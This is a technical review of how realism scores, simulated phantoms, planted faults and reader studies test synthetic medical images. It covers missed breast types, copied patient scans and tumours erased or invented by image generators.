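An archive of scans may itself be skewed, so it can't show whether synthetic images contain a subtype of a disease too rarely. Some researchers therefore train generative models on images from a stochastic image model, which draws random images according to mathematical rules. Its designers wrote those rules, so they know how often each kind of image should occur and which kinds should never occur. These experiments involve both simulated images, which the stochastic image model draws, and synthetic images, which the generative model produces after learning from the simulated ones.

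When synthetic images don't match scans of patients, the cause might be the scanner, the hospital's choice of patients or the generative model. Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing the Ability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that simulated images contain no uncharacterised sources of variation. The simulation can also produce as many new images as researchers need. They can score one simulated collection against another to find out what a perfect model would get, and count anything worse as error.

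### Correct averages and missing groups

The same group began with a pilot study, *Evaluating Procedures for Establishing Generative Adversarial Network-based Stochastic Image Models* (Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues, 2022). They trained StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, on three datasets of simulated angiograms, which are X-ray images of blood vessels. Each image shows one vessel, normally 20 pixels thick. In half the images the vessel has a bulge, called an aneurysm, with an average thickness of 23, 27 or 33 pixels depending on the dataset. A doctor would use this thickness to find the aneurysm. The FID was about the same for all three datasets, but the larger the aneurysms, the further the distribution of vessel thickness in the generated images was from the true one.

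The main study, *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* (Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues, 2022), used three families of simulated images. The first imitates the cloudy texture of a mammogram in five versions, four of which radiologists had judged realistic in earlier work. The second imitates speckle, the grain in an ultrasound image, at four densities of the tiny scatterers that cause it. The third consists of slices through breast phantoms, which are digital breasts generated at random by software from the FDA's VICTRE project. For each texture version and speckle density, the researchers trained a separate StyleGAN2 on 100,000 images. They trained another on 130,000 slices from 1,000 phantoms. For each network, they compared 10,000 synthetic images with 10,000 simulated ones.

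Some of the statistics checked in these experiments describe a whole collection of images, while others are measured in each image. Suppose, for example, that half of all breasts are pure fat and half are pure glandular tissue. A model that makes every breast an even mixture will reproduce the pooled grey levels exactly, but none of its images will resemble a breast from that population. Measuring the ratio of fat to glandular tissue in each image would reveal the error.

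The GANs reproduced the pooled statistics well. Grey levels matched closely, as did the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly the brightness at one point predicts the brightness a given distance away. The images also looked right, apart from some broken ligaments in the breast slices. But the statistics measured on individual images were wrong in several ways.

For the mammographic textures, the researchers measured 17 features in each image, such as contrast and coarseness. They also built a mixed dataset in which half the images were blurred, as if from a second hospital with a less sharp scanner. The GAN trained on this mixture failed to reproduce the part of the coarseness and complexity distributions that belonged to the blurred images. Yet its FID was about as good as that of GANs trained on a single class.

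For ultrasound, they divided the mean intensity of each image by its standard deviation and squared the result to get a signal-to-noise figure, SNR². From it one can estimate N, the number of scatterers in the smallest volume that the scanner can resolve:

N = SNR² / (1 − SNR²)

At the three lower densities, the synthetic images gave nearly the right N. At the highest density, the average SNR² was right, at 0.89, but SNR² varied too much from image to image (a standard deviation of 0.047 instead of 0.032). The extra variation raised the average estimate of N from 7.54 to 9.78, because the formula becomes very steep as SNR² approaches 1. Raising SNR² by 0.03 increases N from 0.69 to 0.79 if SNR² starts at 0.41, but from 8.1 to 11.5 if it starts at 0.89. The test is somewhat unfair at the highest density, since nobody can estimate N accurately there even from the simulated images.

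The mixtures of two speckle densities are more informative. With an even split, the GAN spread both groups out and produced too many images in between. With a 95% to 5% split, it did not reproduce the 5% group. The researchers' own summary measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also failed to reveal this loss. It compares two distributions and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and the mixture that had lost a group got one of the best (lowest) values. This is possible because dropping a 5% group completely adds only about 0.025 to the divergence, even if that group has nothing in common with the rest. The loss is visible when the distribution is plotted on a logarithmic scale. FID for this mixture was among the higher values, but it could not have shown what was wrong.

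The breast phantoms come in four types, from fatty to dense, that differ clearly in their ratio of fat to glandular tissue. All four appear in the simulated slices at their clinical frequencies, but the GAN left out or distorted many of them. During training, its FID levelled off as expected, while the error in the tissue ratio kept fluctuating. A developer who stopped training when the FID levelled off would not have known which breast types the model could produce.

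All this concerns a single GAN design at its default settings, so careful tuning or a different design might have avoided the failures.

### The 2023 challenge

*Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that tested that possibility. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine invited anyone to train a generative model on about 108,000 breast phantom slices. The organisers chose these phantoms partly because a simulated trial using them had replicated a human trial. Fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense breasts appeared in the ratio 1:4:4:1, roughly as in the population, but the organisers did not tell entrants the ratio.

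Twelve users sent in 58 submissions, and the organisers took one from each user. Before ranking these, they removed any with an FID above 30 or with near-copies of training images. Two failed on FID and a third failed on both counts, which left nine to rank.

1. Software separated each image into fat, glandular tissue, skin and ligaments, and measured more than 3,400 features of texture, shape, brightness and ligament structure.
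2. A principal component analysis reduced these to the ten combinations that varied most in the training images.
3. The organisers drew 10,000 random pairs of training images and recorded how far apart the two images in each pair were. They did the same for pairs of one training image and one synthetic image.
4. The score was the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of distances, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. It is zero if synthetic images are as close to training images as training images are to each other.

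A latent diffusion model won, and GANs with a second network to sharpen their output came second and third. FID was useful as a coarse filter, because the entries it removed had visibly unrealistic images. It was much less useful for choosing among the nine finalists, whose final ranking correlated poorly with their ranking by FID.

The official ranking also reflects a choice to weight the features equally. The winner came eighth out of nine on texture. The runner-up came first on texture but eighth on the ratio of fat to glandular tissue, where the entry placed fourth overall did best. A user who cared mainly about breast density could reasonably have picked a different winner.

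To see which breast types each model had reproduced, the organisers trained a classifier on labelled slices and calculated coverage separately for each type, using simulated images in place of real ones.

| Place | Kind of model | Share of each type (%); target 10, 40, 40, 10 | Coverage of each type; target about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latent diffusion | 10, 41, 39, 10 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
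| 2 | GAN | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 |
| 3 | GAN | 10, 40, 40, 10 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 |
| 4 | Diffusion–GAN hybrid | 3, 30, 55, 12 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 5 | GAN | 9, 39, 35, 17 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 6 | Latent diffusion | 12, 46, 38, 4 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 7 | GAN | 11, 40, 40, 9 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6 |
| 8 | GAN | 11, 43, 35, 11 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 9 | GAN | 14, 42, 40, 4 | 0.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 |

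Both columns list the types from fatty to dense. Most of the shares look good, and those of the second and third entries are perfect. But eight of the nine models have a coverage of zero for fatty breasts. The classifier had to assign every image to one of the four types, so it counted an image as fatty if that was the closest type, even if the resemblance was poor. Rarity can't fully explain the zeros, because dense breasts were equally rare and the better GANs covered most of them.

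Some of those zeros may exaggerate the problem. The software distinguished tissues by their grey levels, which no entry reproduced perfectly. An image with the right anatomy but slightly wrong grey levels could therefore be given a wrong tissue ratio and be placed far from the real images of its type.

The top three entries all controlled which kind of breast their models generated. The winner used breast area and tissue ratio as inputs. The next two sorted the training images into four groups themselves and specified which group their GANs should generate. This evidently helped the models reproduce each group's share of the images, but it depends on knowing which differences matter. People who work on breast imaging know about density, but a developer training a model on scans of a rare disease may not know that a subtype exists.

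The errors were also surprisingly similar across teams. All nine models made errors in the ligaments, which in these slices are lines one pixel wide that join into a large web. In images from the two latent diffusion models, the ligaments broke off sharply, and in images from the other seven, they faded into the background. Two models produced almost the same ligaments in image after image. In images from three models, 0.5% to 3% of breasts had a gap in their outline. Several models turned the jagged bursts of tissue typical of heterogeneous breasts into rounded splatters, which people scrolling through small images could easily overlook.

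Averaging 10,000 images from each model revealed another fault in seven of them. Tissue in the phantoms is not tied to particular positions, so the average should be almost smooth. Instead it showed faint structures, because these models tended to put fat at certain pixels and glandular tissue at others. Only the latent diffusion models avoided this, but they ranked eighth and last on texture, perhaps because the autoencoder that compresses the images loses fine detail.

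In a follow-up study, *Evaluation of Machine-generated Biomedical Images via A Tally-based Similarity Measure*, Brooks and Deshpande (2025) examined why distances between network features miss faults that people can see. They designed a new procedure for generating images that resemble soft tissue under a microscope, each with exactly 64 bright seeds, and deleted some of the seeds from every image. They then summarised the features by their mean and covariance, as FID does, and computed a related distance between the altered images and a fresh, unaltered collection. The distance rose only from 102.4 with 2% of the seeds deleted to 114.1 with 8% deleted. When they compared the altered images with their own originals, the same losses raised it from 4.9 to 31.7. Ordinary variation between two samples had hidden most of the change. Larger losses were detectable even against the fresh collection,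 where the distance reached 367 with 32% of the seeds deleted.

Their alternative is to list the properties an image must have, set a tolerance for each and count how many the image satisfies. This easily detected an 8% loss of seeds because the number of seeds was on the list, but the method can't detect errors in properties that nobody thought to list.

### Rules about what goes where

Anatomy also has rules about arrangement, such as how many ribs there are and which organs lie next to each other. In *Assessing the capacity of a denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2023), Deshpande, Özbey and colleagues compared a diffusion model with StyleGAN2 on rules of this kind. They used stochastic context models, which produce simple images that must all obey exact constraints.

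In one recipe, each picture is a grid of 64 letters with a fixed number of each letter, such as 24 Hs, 16 Ls and two Ks. A Y is always directly to the right of every X, and a Z directly above every K, V and W. All the diffusion model's pictures had readable letters, compared with 59% of the GAN's. Among 10,000 readable pictures from each model, 9,852 of the diffusion model's had exactly the right number of every letter, compared with 8 of the GAN's. Yet about 99% of both sets passed a standard statistical test of letter frequencies, because the test allows small deviations. An extra rib in a chest image would be a similarly small deviation. The journal version, *Assessing the Capacity of a Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model* (Deshpande, Özbey and colleagues, 2024), gave each model the same computing time and reports the same gap.

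A second recipe scatters points at random and gives each point the region nearer to it than to any other. The result, called a Voronoi diagram, resembles a sheet of cells. The recipe's pictures have 16, 32, 48 or 64 regions, and larger regions are always brighter. Both models also made pictures with numbers in between, such as 40. The geometry of Voronoi diagrams fixes how the number of regions relates to their average size and to the number of corners, so the researchers could check whether the new pictures obeyed these relations. The diffusion model's pictures mostly did and the GAN's mostly did not, although some of the diffusion model's pictures had edges that ended without joining another edge.

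This is some of the best evidence that a generative model can produce correct images it has never seen. It resembles the inference from 9 mm and 11 mm lung nodules to a 10 mm one. A picture with 40 regions has the correct geometry, and it would be a useful addition if the four numbers in the training set were an accident of sampling. But no such picture exists in the population that the recipe defines, so whether it is a success depends on the question. The diffusion model also made pictures with about 80 regions, which is beyond the end of the range. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that interpolation and extrapolation are the same operation for these models. If so, developers can't get interpolation without risking extrapolation.

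The third recipe has eight flag-like patterns on a grid, and 24 of the tiles are never bright. About 1% of the diffusion model's flags had a wrong pattern, and 0.1% had a bright tile in one of those 24 positions, which never happened with the GAN. The diffusion model's mistakes were crisp, correct pieces in the wrong positions, whereas the GAN tended to blend pieces together. Crisp mistakes are arguably more dangerous in medicine, because the piece itself looks right. Almost no flag from either model had exactly the right distribution of brightness, but with 20,480 bright pixels in each flag, the test could detect very slight departures.

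Finally, they trained both models on the breast phantoms.

| | Diffusion model | StyleGAN2 | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.2 | 9.8 | |
| Error in shape (KS statistic) | 0.049 | 0.28 | |
| Error in ligament structure (KS statistic) | 0.006 | 0.19 | |
| Error in tissue ratio (KS statistic) | 0.23 | 0.11 | |
| Shares of the four types, fatty to dense (%) | 21, 44, 29, 6 | 6, 43, 45, 6 | 10, 40, 40, 10 |
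| Coverage of the four types | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.35 to 0.74 | |

The diffusion model had the better FID here and in all three of the simpler tests, and it was also better on most other measures. The exception was the tissue ratio, which defines the breast types. The diffusion model covered every type well but made fatty breasts twice as common as they should be and dense ones little more than half as common. A test that checked only whether each type occurs would not detect this error. Anyone who used the model's images to estimate how a screening device performs across a population would give dense breasts too little weight.

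The diffusion model's ligaments were almost perfect by the summary statistic. But people without medical training who looked at 200 images from each collection saw major breaks in one of every three synthetic images, compared with one of every six training images.

### Newer models

Mode dropping was much less severe in the best diffusion models of 2023 than in the 2022 GANs. Fine connected structures such as ligaments improved less, and a model that was not told which breast type to generate still produced the types at unreliable frequencies.

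No one seems to have published a repeat of these tests with the diffusion and flow models of 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to say how much progress has been made. Developers mostly evaluate those models on real scans. For example, Lei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Stochastic Object Models from Noisy Data via Ambient Measurement-Integrated Diffusion*, trained a diffusion model to produce clean CT images and mammograms using only noisy ones. They added the noise themselves, so they knew its statistics, but nobody knows the true statistics of the tissue underneath. Their best FID on CT was 40.4, against 54.0 for the next best method. This means their images resembled the archive more closely, but it does not show whether the model drops a rare group. *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs* (2025) explicitly leaves it to future experiments to measure whether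 a diffusion model keeps abnormal anatomy at a similar prevalence.

Real scans sometimes follow a rule that researchers can test. A mammogram normally includes two views of each breast, and the two must agree. *MammoFlow* (2026) presents a model that generates both views by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a continuous path from noise to image. Its developers first confirmed that their measure of agreement worsened when they shuffled real pairs. On one of their datasets, they then found no significant difference in agreement between synthetic and real pairs (p = 0.31). This doesn't prove that synthetic pairs are as consistent as real ones, but the test checks anatomy in a way that FID can't. It covers only one rule and doesn't measure how often each type of breast appears.

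Evidence from outside medicine suggests that newer diffusion models still have trouble with exact rules. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied relations such as the one between the height of the sun and the length of a shadow. Models including Stable Diffusion 3.5 learned such rules coarsely but not precisely. The paper's theoretical analysis attributes this to the training objective, which rewards accurate denoising and is incompatible with following a rule strictly. If this is correct, larger training sets alone won't remove the problem.

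### From phantoms to patients

Phantoms are much simpler than patients. For the challenge, the organisers replaced arteries, veins and ducts with glandular tissue and gave the remaining tissues separate ranges of grey so that software could tell them apart. They included no tumours. *Generation of multimodal realistic computational phantoms* likewise acknowledges that its phantoms may not capture the diversity of anatomy and disease that doctors see. Success on such images is therefore weak evidence of success on real ones. Deshpande's *Rule-out tests for deep generative models* names these datasets aptly, because a bad result can disqualify a model for some purpose but a good one can't qualify it.

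A model that does badly here because it breaks ligaments might still do perfectly well on a blurrier scan, since ligaments one pixel wide are unusually hard to draw. On the other hand, the experiments used a hundred thousand training images, far more than most medical developers have. The liver model that Marshall and colleagues trained on slices from 100 patients had much less variety to learn from, and a group that made up 5% of those patients would consist of only five people.

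The simulation recipe stands in for both the patient population and the archive, so these experiments can measure only what a generative model loses or adds when it learns from a training set.

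## Which errors realism scores miss on real scans

Nobody knows the true statistics of real anatomy, so researchers test realism scores by deliberately damaging patients' scans and checking whether the scores get worse. The damage imitates a mistake that a generative model might make, and the researchers know exactly what is wrong because they caused it.

Deo and colleagues did this with brain MRI from two public archives, one of tumours and one of blood vessels. They used about 20 scores to compare each damaged set with a separate set of intact scans. They also ran an existing program that outlines tumours or vessels, and used a separate network to predict the Dice score of each outline. The Dice score is the usual measure of an outline's quality, and runs from 0 to 1 according to how much the outline overlaps the correct one. The network uses only the image and the program's outline, so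 the method also works on synthetic images, which have no correct outline.

### Blurred and missing tumours

Surgeons and radiotherapists need to know where a tumour ends. Deo's team blurred only the band around the tumour's edge, at three strengths, and the predicted Dice score fell from 0.948 to 0.932, 0.893 and 0.845. When they altered the brightness inside the tumour instead, the Dice score fell to 0.881 at the strongest setting. They report negligible changes in almost every realism score, including FID, KID, precision, recall and coverage.

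Their heat map of these changes is weaker evidence than it looks. Each row appears to show how 19 scores changed relative to one another, with one at about 4.24 and the rest near −0.23. But 4.24 is √18, the largest value possible among 19 standardised numbers, and a single extreme change would make the other 18 scores look flat even if they had moved. The finding therefore depends on the raw scores. The fall in outline quality is also only a network's prediction, although it could have been measured directly using the expert outlines that existed for these tumours.

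Nishankar and colleagues ran a better controlled test with their M3-Score, which reports fidelity (a distance similar to KID, where zero is a match), memorisation and coverage separately. Its features come from a network trained on RadImageNet. The team took brain scans on which experts had outlined the tumour and added noise either inside the outline or inside its mirror image in the healthy half of the brain, a region of the same size and shape. At the three highest noise levels, noise in the tumour raised the M3 fidelity distance 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as noise in healthy tissue did. For KID, the ratio was only 1.06 to 1.08.

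The medical network was more sensitive to damage in tumours than in healthy brain, but only when the damage was severe. At lower noise levels the M3 distance was zero, and at the first level where it rose above zero, the confidence interval for the tumour-to-healthy ratio (0.94 to 2.14) included 1. Blacking out the region completely gave a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3 for every score tested, so the scores changed only slightly more for a missing tumour than for missing healthy tissue.

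Nishankar and colleagues also placed a black square, 64 pixels wide, in the middle of real brain scans. The M3 distance from intact real scans was 0.044 for these altered scans and 0.073 for undamaged synthetic scans, so the altered scans counted as more realistic. FID gave the opposite order, with 212.7 for the altered scans and 68.4 for the synthetic ones. Nishankar and colleagues interpret the low M3 distance as robustness to artefacts, but it could equally be a failure of the metric, since a realism score should detect a black square in the middle of a brain.

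### Impossible breast shapes

Anatomical errors also appear in finished datasets with ordinary scores. In *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues (2025) examined two sets of synthetic mammograms at the FDA. One came from a latent diffusion model trained on Swedish screening images and had an FID of 22. The other came from StyleGAN2 trained on Vietnamese images and had an FID of 43. Both scores are within the range of 10 to 50 that other groups report for such images. Yet some of the breasts had several nipples, others met the chest wall at a sharp angle, and a few were grossly malformed.

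The detector relies on the fact that the outline of a breast curves gently except at the nipple. Software traces the outline from top to bottom, divides it into 64 stretches and adds up the changes of direction within each. It then counts the stretches by how sharply they turn, so a second nipple shows up as an extra sharp turn. An isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random, uses these counts to find unusual images, which take fewer splits to separate from the rest. Trained on real mammograms, it ranks the synthetic ones from most to least abnormal.

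Three imaging scientists checked the detector's ranking. For each set, the researchers picked 30 images, with ten from the most abnormal 1%, ten from the next 9% and ten from the remainder. The scientists viewed all 435 possible pairs and chose the image with the more abnormal shape in each. Images from the most abnormal 1% were chosen in 66% of their comparisons in the Swedish-trained set and 68% in the other, compared with 37% and 39% for the remainder. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the detector and the scientists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.45 and 0.43. Both values mean agreement on about 72% of pairs. Closer agreement was unlikely because images with neighbouring ranks look much alike.

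Deshpande and colleagues estimate that the detector could make a search for bad images 14 times as productive, but they treat the share of comparisons an image wins as the chance that it has an artefact, and these are different quantities. The detector also checks only the outline, not the tissue inside, and they did not study whether the deformed images would cause clinical harm. On real mammograms, it flagged surgical scars, skin folds and views that missed the nipple, so automatically deleting everything it flags would remove some anatomy that real patients have.

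A set of synthetic images can have a respectable FID even if some of them are badly deformed. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of the synthetic images (a thousand images in the Swedish-trained set) are so deformed that their values are off by 3 units. The mean moves by 0.03 and the standard deviation rises to about 1.044, so the Fréchet distance is about 0.003. Shifting every image by 0.05 units, which nobody would see, gives nearly the same distance.

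### Rare anatomy and lost variety

The posterior communicating artery is a small vessel at the base of the brain. In the scans that Deo's team used, about 40% of people had it on both sides, 40% on one side and 20% on neither. The team removed everyone in the last group, to imitate a model that fails to generate that anatomy, and compared the remaining scans with a set that still included all three groups. FID and KID improved despite the missing group. Because the vessel is so small, the features may have barely reflected it, and the scores may have changed by chance. Recall gave a better indication of the loss. The predicted outline quality barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.904, so checking the images with a segmentation program would not have revealed the loss.

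Seyfarth and colleagues ran a larger benchmark of this kind on lung CT and chest X-rays, with 233 combinations of fault and severity. They repeated most comparisons 20 times with different patients. A score counted as detecting a fault only if it worsened reliably and by more than it normally varies between sets of undamaged scans. No score detected every fault, and mode dropping was among the hardest to detect in both kinds of image.

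Combining scores can help. In the CT experiments, FID alone predicted the severity of mode dropping less accurately than always guessing the average (R² = −0.104). Adding a measure of how much the images vary raised R² to 0.731. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it is probably one of the more favorable ones.

Naeem and colleagues had described a fault in recall, which draws oversized balls around synthetic images when those images are sparse. Nishankar's team measured this fault by deleting 80% of the synthetic brain scans. Recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, while coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152, as it should. Because the team deleted images at random, the test shows how the two measures change when the sample is thinner, not when one kind of patient is missing, although the team calls it mode dropping.

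The undiminished set is an example of synthetic scans that look real but lack variety. Its slices, generated by a diffusion model, were hard to tell from real ones by eye, and its fidelity distance was the lowest of any synthetic set in the study. Yet it covered only 38% of the real scans, compared with 97% for a set of scans from other real patients.

### Copies of training patients

Copying real scans usually improves a realism score. When Deo's team replaced up to 45% of a set with copies of training scans, FID and KID improved, and the predicted outline quality stayed at about 0.91. When Nishankar's team replaced half of their synthetic scans with almost unaltered copies of real ones, the fidelity distance fell from 0.073 to 0.017 and coverage rose from 38% to 98%. In the benchmark by Seyfarth and colleagues, none of the general scores reliably detected planted copies, but a detector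 built for the purpose found the exact copies. Scoring against held-out images instead of training images offers little protection against this problem. When Seyfarth's team ranked their X-ray models both ways, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

Models can copy training images without any help. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained latent diffusion models on four collections and generated as many synthetic images as there were training images. They then searched for copies, including flipped and rotated ones, using a network trained to recognise altered versions of the same scan. On average, the network classed 68.7% of the synthetic images as copies, and 37.2% of the training images had been copied at least once.

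| Collection | Training images | Real images used to set the threshold | Training images copied | Synthetic images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-artery CT (small 3D patches) | 242 | 58 | 40.5–43.8% | 83.1–91.7% |
| Knee MRI (3D) | 904 | 226 | 40.2–48.2% | 76.1–87.4% |
| Brain MRI (3D) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 24.8–30.8% | 37.3–51.0% |
| X-ray (2D) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The ranges cover two different diffusion models. These rates need a baseline, because different patients can look alike. In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), almost 10% of real training photographs had a near twin elsewhere in the training set. Dar's team set their threshold so that 5% of the training images had a match among real patients the model had never seen. For the brain MRI and X-ray collections, 5% is a fair baseline, and the models' rates were five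 or six times as high. The heart and knee collections had four times as many synthetic images as unseen real ones, which made chance matches more likely, but chance would still produce matches for at most about 19% of the training images (1 − 0.95⁴), less than half the rate they found. For most combinations of model and collection, one person also labelled 100 pairs by eye. Measured against those labels, the detector found 81% to 100% of the copies and wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of the new images.

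The same arithmetic makes the later counts by Seyfarth and colleagues harder to interpret. Their detector matched 338 of 10,000 training X-rays to images from one model and 620 to images from another, but about 500 would match even if the X-rays came from unseen patients. The two models can still be compared, because the detector used the same threshold for both. The model with more matches had the lowest FID. The same was true of the CT models, where 380 of 800 training scans matched for the model with the lowest FID, compared with 257 for the other. Choosing a model by its FID may therefore mean choosing one that copies more.

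Copy detectors can also give false positives. In the CT experiment, the detector flagged 790 of one GAN's synthetic scans as copies, but they matched only five training scans in total. The GAN may have generated nearly the same images repeatedly, or the detector may have failed to distinguish its images, as Dar and colleagues found with a weak GAN whose supposed copies had little in common with the originals.

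Other groups report far less copying. For *CRAFT* (2026), a method of fine-tuning medical image generators, researchers compared every synthetic image with every training image on a standard index of structural similarity. No pair scored above 0.95, even for a collection with only 454 training images, but a copy that had shifted or turned slightly could fall below this strict threshold. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), a simple pixel correlation found simulated copies that kept their layout, but only a learned detector also found geometrically transformed ones. Nishankar's team estimated a copying rate of 1% for their brain MRI model, but they searched only 500 of its 38,781 training slices, so a copy of any other slice might not have counted.

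The disagreement is partly about what counts as a copy. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) reserves the word "duplicate" for images that differ only in things like noise, brightness or position, and classes those with small anatomical differences as merely similar. Training also affects how much a model copies. Dar's team found less copying with larger training sets, smaller networks and random alterations of the training images, and more when training went on too long. To get a model that copied heavily, *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) repeated some training images up to 15 times, extended the training and gave each image its own text description. A developer with a few hundred scans of a rare disease may unintentionally create similar conditions.

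A copy is linked to a patient but adds nothing to the archive, so heavy copying can leave very few new images. The heart CT model with the highest copying rate produced 242 synthetic images, and about 222 of them were copies of about 106 training patches, small blocks cut from scans around plaques. The collection therefore held about 20 new images and, on average, about two copies of each of those patches. Counting the images to estimate how common a finding is would give the most weight to the patches copied most often. Copies can also be worse than the originals. The synthetic knee images kept the overall structure of the training scans but lost small details, so a copy might not show a minor injury.

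### Lesions added or erased in translation

When a model translates a patient's scan into another kind of scan, its mistakes affect that patient. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, translated brain MRI from one contrast to another using a type of GAN that learns from two unmatched collections of scans. They varied the share of scans with tumours in the target collection. The model tended to remove tumours from patients' scans when that share was low, and added them to scans of healthy brains when it was high.

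The model was trained to make its output resemble the target collection as a whole. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have a tumour but only 10% of the target scans show one. A faithful translation keeps all 50 tumours, but a translation that matches the target has to erase 40 of them. If a single feature is 1 for a tumour and 0 for none, the faithful translation has a Fréchet distance of 0.4² + 0.2², or 0.20, from the target collection, while the other has a distance of 0. A developer who chose between them by FID, where lower is better, would therefore pick the translation that erased 40 tumours.

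Balancing the two collections would prevent this for tumours, but only because someone has labelled them. Training on matched pairs removes much of the pressure, since the model then has to reproduce each patient's own second scan. It also allows paired measures, but Nishankar and colleagues cite clinical examples from several kinds of imaging in which the two most common ones, SSIM and PSNR, missed local structural errors. They also acknowledge that their noise experiment does not show whether the M3-Score can detect an invented or missing lesion. To test this, researchers would need a generator that places lesions at specified locations, and expert outlines to check it against.

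### Whether medical features help

Woodland and colleagues studied 16 generative models across four kinds of medical image and found that networks trained on photographs agreed better with experts. Nishankar's team report that the rankings from the RadImageNet networks were also volatile in that study. However, Nishankar's team also report that Konz and colleagues' radiomic distance beat FID and KID in several tests and correlated strongly with radiologists' ratings of quality.

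The planted faults allow a more direct comparison because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of quality. When Seyfarth and colleagues changed only the network, the result changed in 38% of the CT comparisons and 61% of the X-ray comparisons. In these cases, either only one network detected the fault, or the two networks began detecting it at different severities. For X-rays, the RadImageNet network detected changes in brightness at lower severity, while the network trained on photographs was more sensitive to poor image quality, dropped modes and incoherent anatomy. For CT, they compared two medical networks, which also produced different results.

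The features used to compute FID also affect which model ranks first. For 24 X-ray generators that differed only in the autoencoder, the FID rankings from RadImageNet and Inception features had a correlation of just 0.447, and a different generator came first in each. The radiomic distance doesn't settle which ranking is right, because it gave the same ranking as RadImageNet FID when comparing two X-ray generators but the opposite ranking in the equivalent CT comparison.

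For CT, the researchers also compared synthetic and real scans on properties that a doctor would recognise. They measured the volumes of the lungs, heart and aorta, and used CT-CLIP, a model trained on scans and text, to score each scan for 18 kinds of abnormality. Across 27 generators, FID with medical features explained at most 12% of the differences in how well synthetic organ volumes matched real ones. Its typical correlation with the match on abnormalities was slightly negative (−0.19), and 0.27 when FID used a newer network trained on CT. These figures are not conclusive, because CT-CLIP can make mistakes on synthetic scans too, but training the feature network on medical images is clearly not enough to make FID a measure of clinical content.

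### When a lower FID goes with better clinical content

The best evidence in favour of FID comes from *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk, 2026), which tested whether a medical diffusion model benefits from first learning on everyday photographs. The researchers trained two copies of one model on CT and MRI slices from RadImageNet, one from scratch and the other already trained on photographs. Each copy then generated 100,000 images covering 19 classes of pathology, in the same proportions as a pool of real images.

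| Training images for the classifier | FID | Radiomic distance | Pathology classification (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, model trained from scratch | 72.67 | 87.46 | 0.43 |
| Synthetic, model started on photographs | 40.81 | 37.99 | 0.47 |
| Real | | | 0.72 |

Macro-F1 measures classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1, and gives every class equal weight, however rare. All three measures favour the same model. The agreement with the radiomic distance is useful because that distance uses 93 standard measurements and no neural network. However, while FID fell by 44%, macro-F1 rose by only 0.04, about 14% of the 0.29 gap between the weaker model and real images. The comparison also included only two models. Georgiou and colleagues call the measures proxies and say that experts would have to evaluate the images before anyone claimed they were clinically useful.

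FID tracked clinical content here but not across the 27 CT generators, probably because of how the models differed. Starting from photographs seems to have made one model better at nearly everything, including the spatial organisation of its images, so any sensible measure would rank it higher. FID is similarly dependable when a fault affects every image as a whole. In tests by Nishankar's team, it rose at every step as they added more noise or blur to real scans. But the size of the rise can mislead. In experiments by Deo and colleagues, FID rose sharply with two types of noise, but at the highest level one of them reduced the predicted outline quality from 0.907 to 0.80 and the other to 0.45.

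In the CT generators, an autoencoder that compresses scans more heavily discards more detail but gives the diffusion model a simpler distribution to learn. The generator with the lowest (best) FID used an autoencoder that ranked 25th of 27 for how accurately it reproduced a real scan. The generator with the most accurate autoencoder ranked 22nd by FID, yet it matched real scans better than the lowest-FID generator on 12 of the 18 abnormalities.

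FID seems to undervalue fine detail in such cases. Georgiou's team saw a hint of this among their own models. The largest model, trained for only half as many passes through the data as the medium-sized one, reproduced fine detail more faithfully, but its FID was very slightly worse (32.83 against 32.34). Losing fine detail might not matter for a large tumour, but hairline fractures and clusters of tiny calcifications in the breast are themselves fine details.

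## What it shows when doctors cannot tell synthetic images from real ones

Radiologists know what a hairline fracture looks like and can judge a single image, which is not possible with a realism score. Many developers therefore ask doctors to tell synthetic images from real ones, and report a high error rate among the doctors as a sign of quality.

### Two ways to test a reader

In a visual Turing test, a reader sees images one at a time and labels each as real or synthetic. The result depends on both how good the images are and how suspicious the reader is. Abidalkareem, Ibrahim and Zhuang (2026), in *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*, generated photographs of diseased retinas with a diffusion model. Two ophthalmologists recognised 41.3% of the images they reviewed as synthetic, which the team takes as a sign of strong visual realism.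 But the team does not report how often the ophthalmologists called real photographs synthetic. If that rate was also 41%, they were guessing, whereas a rate of 5% would mean they could often tell the two apart.

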